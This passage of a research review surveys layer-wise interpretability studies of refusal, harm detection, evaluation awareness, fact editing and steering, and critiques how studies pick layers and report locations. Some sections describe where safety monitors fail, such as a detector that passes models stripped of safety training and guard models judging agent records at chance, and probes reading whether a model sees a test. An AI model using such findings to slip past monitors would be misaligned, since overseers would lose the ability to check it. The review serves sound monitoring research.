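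Refused and complied responses differed most along the harm direction at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations. But most of the difference between them was in other directions. At every layer, the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. The length of the overall difference also kept growing, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and assembles the refusal in late ones.

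The refusal difference grew at a nearly constant relative rate, by about 30% per layer from layer 4 to layer 11 and about 29% per layer from layer 11 to layer 18. The growth looks late only because the largest absolute increases come at the end of this range. Some of it probably reflects growth in the activations themselves, which are unusually long at layer 18. Dividing the difference by the spread within each group would show how much growth remains.

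The two directions also come from different token positions, one in prompts and the other in responses. Llorente-Saguer found that position alone can rotate a direction by a large angle. Chua and colleagues found alignment between prompts and responses, which suggests that position isn't the whole explanation, but they studied other models.

Steering provides a second kind of curve. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction while Sarvam wrote its response, then counted the harmful requests it had previously complied with but now refused.

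| Layer | Requests now refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

They take the fall as a sign that refusal or compliance is determined around layers 11 and 12. But the curve declines over at least four layers and has no uncertainty intervals. In their main experiment, with the same strength at layer 10, the figure was 65%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 78%, so the results vary considerably between samples. The fall may also occur because later injections pass through fewer layers and because an addition of fixed size is a smaller share of a larger activation. A random direction of the same size changed only about 13% of responses, so the harm direction almost certainly has an effect.

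The effect depended on repeating the addition at every generated token. A single addition at layer 10 raised the log-probability of a refusal word by 1.70 at that layer, measured with the logit lens. The gain was still 1.62 at layer 12, but fell to 0.62 at layer 14 and was gone by the last layer. If refusal builds up while the model writes, a depth curve from one token position describes only part of the process. Kompella and Mahajan also checked a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found a similar late contribution to refusal words. That model doesn't write out its reasoning, so the check could not test whether refusal builds up this way.

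A smaller study also points to the middle layers. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu averaged the activations of the first eight response tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model. Refusals and harmful answers differed most at layer 9, relative to the spread within each group. However, both were also farthest from benign answers at that layer, so the peak may reflect how this model separates responses in general more than anything specific to refusal. The sample had only 47 harmful answers, against 752 refusals, and Xu did not test how much the peak might move with another sample.

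### When refusal becomes words

The sharpest change in the refusal studies is in the ranking of the word "sorry". Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 27. All 17 began "I'm sorry, but I". At layer 18, "sorry" was never the top-ranked word. It first reached the top at layer 22, in 14 replies, and by layer 23 it had done so in all of them.

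The rank clearly jumps between layers 21 and 22, where a sign test on the 14 replies that changed would give a p-value of about 0.0001. It is less clear that anything else jumps, because a word's rank can change suddenly while its logit rises steadily. The 17 replies are also nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than 17 varied refusals would.

Howard and colleagues warn that this readout "does not identify a causal refusal decision point". "Sorry" is the third token of the reply, so the model has already written "I'm" before predicting it. The location also depends on which word is tracked. In nine of ten examples, the word that begins the refusal itself ("cannot", or the first part of "can't" or "don't") first reached the top rank between layers 19 and 27.

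Howard and colleagues could predict whether a model would refuse before it began its reply. Their linear classifier, which used activations at the last token of the prompt, had AUROCs of 0.992 to 0.996 in seven models. They chose its layer by validation error, which gave layer 22 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report how its accuracy varies by layer, so it could be nearly the same at many other layers.

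Layer 22 was also the best layer in Qwen2.5-7B for telling ten categories of harm apart, such as violence and fraud-like criminal planning. The average AUROC there was 0.937, with a 95% interval of 0.926 to 0.948. But it was already 0.903 at layer 0, where the model has barely processed the text. An onset rule would place the harm categories at layer 0 and a peak rule at layer 22, where "sorry" appears. The modest gain with depth doesn't favour either layer as the place where the model recognises harm.

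Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how a model refuses as well as whether it does. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own system prompt, both of which Gemma-2-9B refuses. At layers 9, 20 and 31 of this 42-layer model, they switched off the 250 sparse features most associated with each kind of request and rated the replies for compliance from 0 to 5.

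| Layer | Harm features: harmful requests | Harm features: system-prompt questions | System-prompt features: system-prompt questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | – | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.20 |

The harm features had almost no effect at layer 9, affected only harmful requests at layer 20, and affected both harmful and harmless requests at layer 31. Replies to harmful requests also changed style at layer 31, from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings about danger. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 20 represents the category of the request and layer 31 represents the language of refusal.

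With only three layers measured, we can't tell whether the effect of the harm features jumps or rises gradually between layers 9 and 20. The study's bootstrap intervals are wide because each condition has only 10 to 20 prompts. For harmful requests, the 95% interval for the effect is 0.30 to 1.50 at layer 20 and 0.15 to 1.50 at layer 31. These intervals support an effect at both layers, but not a boundary between them.

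In another of their experiments, adding the harm direction at layer 20 for questions about the system prompt raised the rate of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused, but in different language. A direction can therefore influence wording as early as layer 20, so the division between category and wording is not sharp. They could not make a fair comparison with layer 31, where strong additions produced incoherent text.

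### Harmful intent across all layers

Other researchers follow one score through the whole stack. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *HERALD*, calculate a harm direction at every layer of four models, adjusting the difference in class means for the spread within each class. They then measure

pₗ = (hₗ · vₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖)

where hₗ is the activation at the prompt's last token and vₗ is the harm direction. For harmful prompts, this cosine stays near zero until about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or more. For benign prompts, it fluctuates around zero.

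Mohammad and Bayazıt also give a theoretical argument for the rise, but they assume that projections of harmful prompts increase with depth, which is what they are trying to prove. Their plots are better evidence and show a gradual rise, though they did not test this pattern against a step or a bent line.

Mohammad and Bayazıt define the onset layer as the first layer where the projection exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold. It is about layer 7 for disguised requests and about layer 19 for prompts involving social stereotypes. Because a single layer above the threshold counts as an onset, false onsets can be common. Mohammad and Bayazıt give no false detection rate.

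The gap between layers 7 and 19 may also reflect a weaker signal for stereotypes, whose projections rose less consistently. The early onset for disguised requests is also surprising because Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the purpose of these requests becomes clear gradually. Unusual formatting could produce an early signal even if the harmful purpose became readable only later.

Adding the onset layer to their detector of harmful prompts raised average macro-F1 by only 0.2 points in each of the three models they tested this way, less than the 0.5 points they treat as significant. On a collection of disguised requests, the gain was 0.5 points for one model. Early layers were already informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detector scored 80.4 with layers up to 10, 84.2 with the middle third and 84.9 with the layers from 22 onwards. In Mistral-7B, it did slightly better with the middle third than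 with the last.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measure a quantity less directly related to harm. They use the logit lens at each position in a prompt to calculate the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. They then measure whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the course of the prompt. Repeating this at eight layers of each model gives a short curve of the trend against depth.

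The trend separated harmful from benign prompts best between about 50% and 85% of the model's depth. The best position averaged about 69% across three models, which corresponds to layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 in Qwen3-8B and layer 19 in Gemma-7B. Nikolenko and colleagues call this depth analysis exploratory and note that the best layer varies by model. In Llama, the nearest layers measured on either side were 17 and 26, so the true peak could easily be a few layers away.

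The fall in AUROC at the end of the network also differs between models. For one measure of the trend, AUROC dropped from 0.796 near 69% of the depth to 0.458 at the last layer in Gemma, but only from 0.752 to 0.743 in Qwen. The evidence fits a broad peak in Gemma and something closer to a plateau in Qwen. The study tests whether harmful and benign prompts differ at a given layer, but it doesn't test whether one layer separates them better than another.

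The peak probably doesn't reflect harmful intent. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the benign prompts with ones written to resemble harmful requests, the average AUROC of their strongest measure in Llama fell from 0.941 to 0.348. A score below 0.5 means the measure tended to rate the benign prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the signal captures how prompts are composed rather than what they mean. The Llama and Gemma versions they used are base models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests as chat models are, so the curves provide little evidence about refusal.

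### Disguised requests

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, don't use harmful examples to build their detector at all. They record how the last token's activation changes from each layer to the next on 200 ordinary prompts. A new prompt gets a high score at a layer if the change there is unusual:

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖, with δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

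where μₗ and σₗ are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension on the ordinary prompts.

Min and colleagues compared AUROC at each layer and found what they call preliminary evidence that different threats stand out at different depths. Disguised harmful requests produced their largest anomalies at layers 0 to 5. Prompt injections, which hide instructions inside material such as an email, produced theirs at layers 9 to 25. Backdoors, hidden behaviours planted during training, mostly stood out in later layers.

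The layer bands are imprecise. Layers 9 to 25 would cover parts of the early, middle and late thirds of a 32-layer model. For backdoors, the best single layer was in the last third in 34 of 56 combinations of model, task and attack. In Llama-3-8B, it was there in only 4 of 14, and the best layers ranged from 3 to 29. The pattern is based on peak layers, and no uncertainty interval or statistical test shows how far those peaks would move on new prompts.

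Detecting an anomaly is also different from detecting harm. The detector flagged at least 92% of one common kind of disguised request in every model. In Llama-3-8B, it flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests, not far above its false-alarm rate of 13% to 22% across models. The early band in Llama therefore probably reflects the unusual form of disguised requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, the detector flagged 92% of the plain requests, so their content seems to matter more there. Injections are the most relevant case for user intent, because the model has to distinguish the user's request from an instruction in the material. However, an unusual change in activation doesn't show that the model has made this distinction.

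Hoffend (2025), a student researcher writing on the LessWrong forum, reports a different pattern for disguised requests in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. Hoffend scored each of 300 cases by taking the cosine distance between a base prompt and a harmful variant, then subtracting the distance between the base prompt and a harmless paraphrase. For plain harmful requests, the score rose through most of the layers, peaked at layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For disguised requests, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

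One interpretation is that late layers override a recognition of harm. Hoffend lists other explanations, including the unusual structure of disguised prompts, and says the missing control is a set of benign prompts with the same formatting. There may be a more basic problem with the prompt pairs. In the disguised example printed in the post, the base prompt and the variant contain the same question and differ only in the surrounding text, so the score measures the effect of that text, not the difference between a harmless and a harmful aim.

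Part of the rise for plain requests also results from how it was measured. Hoffend measured activations at an added space that was identical in every case. In the first layers, this token has nearly the same activation whatever precedes it, so the distance starts near zero and can grow only as attention brings in information from the prompt. The rise and the late fall both come from average curves in a single model, and neither location was tested.

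### Comparing the locations

| Study | Change measured | Shape | Location | Source of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | Similarity of harm and refusal directions | Peak, then fall | Layer 12, then 20–28 of 32 | Plot |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Refusal along the harm direction | Peak | Layer 9 of 19 | Highest value |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Size of the refusal difference | Rise | Up to the last layer | Raw length |
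| Xu | Refusals against harmful answers | Peak | Layer 9 of 16 | Highest value |
| Howard and colleagues | "Sorry" becomes the top word | Jump in rank | Layers 22–23 of 28 | First top rank |
| Khindkar and Povarova | Effect of harm features | Unclear | Between layers 9 and 20 of 42 | Three layers |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Projection onto harm direction | Rise | Onset at about layers 7–19 | Threshold |
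| Nikolenko and colleagues | Entropy trend along the prompt | Broad peak | About 50–85% of depth | Best of eight layers |
| Min and colleagues | Anomaly for disguised requests | Peak | Layers 0–5 | Best layers |
| Hoffend | Distance for plain requests | Rise | Peak at layers 75–77 of 80 | Highest value |
| Hoffend | Distance for disguised requests | Peak, then fall | Layer 66 of 80 | Highest value |

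None of these locations comes from a formal change-point test, and none has a confidence interval or a false detection rate. The studies' statistical tests and intervals apply to the size of an effect or the accuracy of a detector at a chosen layer.

The evidence that harm is represented before refusal is somewhat stronger than the evidence for any particular layer. Steering with the harm direction works best in Sarvam's early and middle layers, and refusal words emerge late in Qwen2.5-7B. But these results come from different models and different measurements. Refusal words would also be expected to emerge late because every model has to convert its activations into words near the output, whatever the reply. Comparing refusals with a matched set of ordinary replies that also share a fixed opening would show how much of the late change is specific to refusal.

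A direct test of the order would include harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, as Zhao and colleagues did, and measure both concepts at the same token positions in one model. Researchers could then resample the prompts, locate both changes in each resample and calculate the gap between them. If the interval for that gap stayed above both zero and the delay that a difference in signal strength alone would produce, this would be evidence that the model represents harm before it commits to a refusal. Testing user intent as well would require prompts that keep the topic and wording nearly constant while the purpose changes, such as the same question about a poison from a novelist and from someone with a grudge.

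## Change points compared with the usual ways of choosing a layer

Researchers who need a layer for a monitor or a steering experiment usually try every layer and keep the best, fix a range of depths in advance, or combine many layers in one detector. They rarely test whether anything changes at the layers they use. A change-point analysis takes more work than any of these methods, so it is worth doing only if it provides something they don't.

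### Sweeps, bands and combined layers

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used a layer sweep to build TACIT, a detector of unsafe behaviour by AI agents. TACIT runs a record of an agent's actions through a language model and reads the model's activations. They trained a linear probe at every layer, chose the layer with the best score on validation data, retrained the probe at that layer, and scored it once on separate test data.

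The separate test matters because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 36 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors of one percentage point, the highest-scoring one would look about two points better than it was. Correlation between the layers' errors reduces this bias. The separate test removes it from the reported accuracy, but the chosen layer may still be an arbitrary pick from many good ones.

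Fixing a depth band in advance avoids searching for the best layer. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared models that refuse harmful requests equally well, some of which had earlier been trained on harmful examples. At each layer they decoded the 20 most prominent words and counted those that expressed harmful goals or methods. They then averaged the counts over relative depths from 0.45 to 0.90. Averaging over a fixed band avoids selecting a layer that scores well by chance, but it dilutes an effect confined to a few layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference in counts between the two training histories peaked at 0.255 words near the midpoint and averaged 0.106 over the band.

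Combining layers avoids having to choose one. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues) merges probes from different depths into one detector of harmful prompts, with fewer than five million trainable parameters. One version of TACIT selects the most informative dimensions at each layer and feeds them to a single classifier.

### Five summaries of a depth curve

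A sweep produces a depth curve, which researchers can reduce to a single location in several ways. Besides the peak, the onset, the accumulation depth and the change point, some use the centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

c = Σ l·aₗ / Σ aₗ

where aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l.

| Summary | Question it answers | Work beyond the sweep | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
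| Peak layer | Where is the score highest? | Almost none | Noise picks the winner on a plateau |
| Onset layer | Where does the score first beat chance? | Probes for shuffled labels at every layer | Too late for weak signals, too early after a chance run |
| Accumulation depth | By which layer has most of the gain arrived? | Almost none | A noisy maximum moves the target |
| Centre of mass | Where does the score lie on average? | Almost none | Stays near the middle for very different curves |
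| Change point | After which layer does the curve's behaviour switch? | Resampled prompts and simulated curves without a jump | Splits a gradual rise |

The extra work mostly takes little compute, because researchers can store the activations and run the language model only once. An onset rule with 100 shuffles requires 3,200 additional probes in a 32-layer model, but each one is a small classifier.

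The two earlier 12-layer examples show how the summaries differ. In one, accuracy jumps from about 50% to 80% after layer 5, and in the other it climbs by three percentage points per layer. The onset here is the first layer with accuracy above 58.2%, the threshold for 100 test prompts.

| Summary | Sudden rise | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| Peak layer | 8 and 12 (tied) | 12 |
| Onset layer | 6 | 4 |
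| Accumulation depth | 6 | 11 |
| Centre of mass | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Change point | After 5 | After 6, although there is no jump |

The onset and the accumulation depth are at the same layer for the sudden rise and seven layers apart for the steady one. Reporting both therefore gives a rough idea of how many layers a transition spans, without fitting a change-point model.

The centre of mass hardly differs between accuracy curves that jump at different layers, because chance-level accuracy still counts towards each layer's weight. In a 32-layer model where accuracy jumps from 50% to 80%, the centre of mass is at 0.54 of the depth if the jump comes after layer 8, 0.56 if it comes after layer 16 and 0.55 if it comes after layer 24. Subtracting chance accuracy first gives 0.63, 0.76 and 0.89, which at least puts the jumps in the right order.

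In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used the version without this correction. They trained probes to recognise relations between words, such as synonymy, in three models. The centre of mass was near 0.5 for every relation in every model, so they concluded that most of the signal is in the middle layers. But a flat curve would give the same value, and some of theirs were nearly flat. For synonyms in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 72% across layers and peaked at 74%. Their bootstrap intervals for the peak layer were broad, which fits a plateau better than a signal concentrated in the middle.

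### What a better layer gains

In Jiao and Anderson's sweep of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, macro-F1 on the validation data peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and was 79.0 at the last layer. The choice of layer mattered even less in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which tested ten layers in each of three models on truthfulness, sentiment and factual questions. Probe performance varied little from three eighths of the depth onwards, and the layers the study had fixed for its main experiments were on average within 0.004 AUROC of the best.

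Combining layers helps more. TACIT's multi-layer version scored 86.2 on the test data, and its single probe scored 80.7. Depth may not be the main reason for the gain, since the multi-layer version also has far more trainable parameters, about three million compared with the probe's 5,000 or so. When Jiao and Anderson removed all layers after layer 22, the multi-layer version still scored 85.3.

Testing on an unseen benchmark affected the average more than any choice of layer did. When each probe was trained on five of the six benchmarks and tested on the sixth, the average fell to 62.6 for the single probe and 65.7 for the multi-layer version.

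Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, found a similar pattern for harmful prompts in nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the models. Its last column gives results for detectors tested on each of seven benchmarks after training on the other six.

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe prompts caught at 3% false alarms | AUROC on a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.933 | – | – |
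| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| Linear probes from all layers | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.898 |

Choosing the best layer instead of the last raised AUROC by 0.008, and combining all layers raised it by another 0.013. Combining layers helped more at a strict false-alarm rate and on new benchmarks. But a detector that combined every layer's projection onto the difference between class means reached an AUROC of only 0.911, below the best single layer, although it matched the combined linear probes on new benchmarks.

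### The level of a signal and its movement

Sim and Park designed Geometry-Lite to find out what makes a multi-layer detector work. At each layer, it calculates how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary, using three different definitions of that distance. This gives three curves over depth for every prompt. Geometry-Lite summarises each curve with 13 numbers, which fall into three groups:

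- Level: where the curve lies, such as its final value, its most unsafe value and the share of layers on the unsafe side.
- Layer-to-layer change: how much the curve moves towards the unsafe side between neighbouring layers, over the whole stack and over its last third.
- Shape: the first layer at which the curve crosses the boundary, the total length of its path, and how directly it moves.

A detector that used only the level features had an AUROC of 0.954, almost the same as the full detector's 0.955. The layer-to-layer change features alone reached 0.900, and the shape features alone reached 0.851. Detection therefore depends on how far a prompt lies on the unsafe side and for how many layers, and hardly at all on its path across the layers. The layer of the first crossing, which is an onset for a single prompt, is one of the shape features, the weakest group.

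Even the 0.900 may partly reflect the level. If all prompts start at about the same distance from the boundary, those that move furthest towards the unsafe side also tend to end up on that side. On the three hardest benchmarks, adding the change features to the level features raised the share of unsafe prompts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from 29.8% to 30.4% when the tested benchmark's prompts were left out of training.

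These results are about classifying single prompts. They don't rule out a break in the average curve, since a sharp change at layer 12 could be real and still be useless to a detector that already uses the values at layers 13 to 32.

### When no layer reveals the problem

A sweep over layers can't help if the signal looks normal at every depth. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool for checking whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The tool compares 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests at relative depths from 0.4 to 0.8 and keeps the layer where the two groups are furthest apart. A model passes if that separation exceeds 3.5 standard deviations.

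Two of the 14 models in the study passed, with separations of 5.45 and 4.54, although they complied with 97% and 100% of harmful test requests. Messenger then searched relative depths from 0.2 to 0.9. In one of the two missed models, a fine-tuned Llama, the separation never fell below 4.01. The other, a modified version of Gemma-2-9B, had almost the same separation curve as the original. Their lowest values were 3.12 and 3.21, at the same layer, so a rule that flagged the modified model would flag the original too.

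A second check compares the direction that separates the groups with the direction in the original model. To pass, a model needs a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation of less than 20%. Messenger reports that this check catches the modified Gemma, whose similarity fell to 0.70 at some layers. But at the layer where the original separates the groups best, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had dropped by 15%, so the model would pass there. The best layer for separating harmful from harmless requests is evidently not the best for detecting changes to a model.

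The separations are uncertain. The estimate for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 8.37, above its 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to the method, which picks the direction that best separates the available examples. Picking the best layer from the same examples would bias the estimate further. However, two models without safety training had estimates slightly below their intervals (0.69 against a lower limit of 0.76, and 0.48 against 0.52), so selection can't fully explain the mismatch. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate.

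### When a change point is worth the work

A change point is most useful to researchers deciding where to look for a mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. If the interval for a change point covered four layers, researchers could start with those 128 heads. They would still need to examine other layers, because earlier layers may contribute to a change and later ones may complete it. In the lying study by Yang, Chan and colleagues, for instance, the most influential heads were several layers after the point where the truth directions began to diverge.

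Change points can also show whether training has moved a transition. Researchers could run the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, then resample the prompts to get a confidence interval for the distance between the two change points. Peak layers are less suited to this comparison because when several layers score almost equally, small changes in the data can change which one scores highest.

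A change point adds nothing to a layer sweep if the monitor is judged only on accuracy, because it marks where a plateau begins and a later layer may be slightly more accurate. If the curve is completely flat, there is no change point, and any reasonable layer will do.

An earlier layer can be attractive because it saves computation. A monitor that reads layer 22 of 36 doesn't need the remaining layers, and Jiao and Anderson estimate that dropping them would save about 39% of the computation. But a developer who wants the earliest layer with nearly full accuracy can simply decide how much accuracy to give up and find that layer on validation data. The accumulation depth is defined in much the same way.

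### Whether locations carry over between models

Evaluation awareness, meaning information inside a model that distinguishes tests from real use, is the clearest test of whether a location carries over. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) computed a direction at every layer from 203 pairs of contrasting examples, then measured how well each direction separated 200 evaluation prompts from 200 deployment prompts.

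| Model | Relative depth of peak | AUROC at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.38 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 | 0.694 |

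Manek concludes that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness moves from late to early as Qwen and Gemma models get larger. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit this trend, and the two Llama models show no shift. None of the peaks has a confidence interval. The evidence from Gemma rests largely on the 27B model, whose peak AUROC is only 0.586. With 400 prompts, the standard error is nearly 0.03, so the highest AUROC among 46 layers could come close to 0.586 by chance.

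The early peaks in the large Qwen models may not reflect awareness. In the 48-layer 14B model, a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek records activations before each layer's attention block, so at layer 1 each token still has only its initial vector, with no information from the rest of the prompt. He also takes the direction from answer tokens such as "A" and "B", so at this layer it can reflect only the difference between those tokens. A probe there can separate the two kinds of prompt only by the words they contain.

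The 32B model peaks at layer 2, after a single layer of processing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found the highest score for this model at layer 2. This agreement makes it less likely that the peak is due to chance, but both results could come from the same superficial cue.

Some published peaks look like noise. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used the peak AUROC to choose layers for steering. In Gemma 3 4B, AUROC was 0.75 at layer 13 but 0.44 at layers 12 and 14. A rule requiring several consecutive layers above chance would have rejected this peak.

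A relative depth that works in one model is a starting point for the next, but the right depth still has to be measured there. There is stronger evidence that this depth varies between models than that it shifts systematically with model size.

### Editing facts where they seem to be stored

Research on factual knowledge has tested more directly whether finding a location shows where to intervene. A method called causal tracing locates a fact in four steps:

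1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again, so that the probability collapses.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token position in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

If p₀ is the original probability, p₁ the probability with noise and p₂ the probability after the restoration, the tracing effect is

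(p₂ − p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)

which is 0 if restoring the layers does nothing and 1 if it fully repairs the answer.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing effect with the success of ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one feedforward block. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

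ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest. The experiment still shows that researchers can change a fact at layers far from where tracing locates it. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that closely resembles causal tracing. Tracing predicted success on that task, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

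Later studies disagree about how useful tracing is. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at layers with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on four of five measures, by less than half a point on three and by four points on the other, but lost by two points on the fifth. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose the editing layers by trying them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) replaces tracing with a gradient-based method.

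Part of the problem may be that the traced layer is unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), rewording the prompt moved the location of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris between layers 12, 16 and 20. *Moir* (2026) reports that the average peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. An interval for the location would have shown how much of this movement was noise.

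### Steering where a concept is readable

The evidence on steering is just as mixed. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranked layers by the standardised distance between the classes. Steering at the top-ranked layer gave a median of 83% of the improvement possible at the best layer, with 5 test runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers gave 97%.

By contrast, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no general relationship in speech models between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer. The correlation across layers was 0.004 for speakers' sex or gender in one model and 0.64 for their age in another. Wang and colleagues tried to predict the best steering layer from probe accuracy and the number of layers remaining. In one of their three models, the prediction was nine layers too early.

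The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. A standardised distance can still rank layers when accuracy is already at its maximum. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), probes separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every tested layer. Yet removing the refusal direction at layer 16 reduced the model's preference for refusing about 70 times as much as removing it at layer 8.

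The early layers can still matter despite that ratio. Removing the direction from layers 8 to 15 together did have an effect, possibly because later layers can compensate for its removal from one layer but not from all eight.

Measures closer to the output may be better for choosing a layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) scored layers with the logit lens and compared the scores with steering results for 24 concepts in five models. The correlations across layers ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. In a demonstration with two models, steering at the recommended layer changed the text, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

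The layers where an intervention works also depend on the token position and direction it changes. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models month-arithmetic prompts such as "Four months from March is". Changing the representation of "March" affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, probably because attention has already copied the relevant information from that token by the final third. Changing the representation of the predicted month at the last token worked mainly in the final third.

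### Boundaries that match behaviour

One experiment comes close to testing whether boundaries in a similarity curve matter for behaviour. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, converted the activations at every layer of Qwen3-8B into next-token probabilities and measured how similar these probabilities were between layers. Separately, they skipped or repeated every block of consecutive layers and recorded the change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

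Both maps show boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Skipping or repeating a block that spans layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Skipping layers after layer 25, where the layers resemble one another, did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy slightly.

Westerhoff and colleagues call the result correlational and note that it covers one model and one benchmark. They also read the boundaries from the maps without a formal test. A stricter experiment would remove blocks of the same length, since removing more layers does more damage wherever the block lies. If removing a block across layer 6 did more harm than removing an equally long one across layer 5 or 8, the boundary would have a measurable effect on behaviour.

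### Information that the model does not read out

Knowing the correct location helps little in predicting behaviour if the model doesn't use the information there. In *SafeDepth* (2026), for 62 of 200 prompts, a probe at layer 20 identified the prompt as harmful but the model still gave a harmful answer. Skipping or running a single later layer could reverse the outcome for some prompts. Jiao and Anderson found a similar gap in guard models, which other developers had trained to label text as safe or unsafe. For pairs of records that differed only in the description of the tool an agent used, the guards' verdicts were no better than chance, but directions inside the same models ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

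Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used sparse features to examine a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. The features most important to the probe and those most important to the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

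Training can also change how a model uses information it already represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models can judge statements that contain a negation, such as "Paris is not in France". Probes identified true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models (those without training as assistants) didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training largely fixed the answers. By patching activations between versions of a model, Laubrock found that from the middle layers onwards the improvement came from the token positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. Probe accuracy was close to its ceiling both before and after post-training, so a change-point analysis of that accuracy could hardly have detected the improvement.
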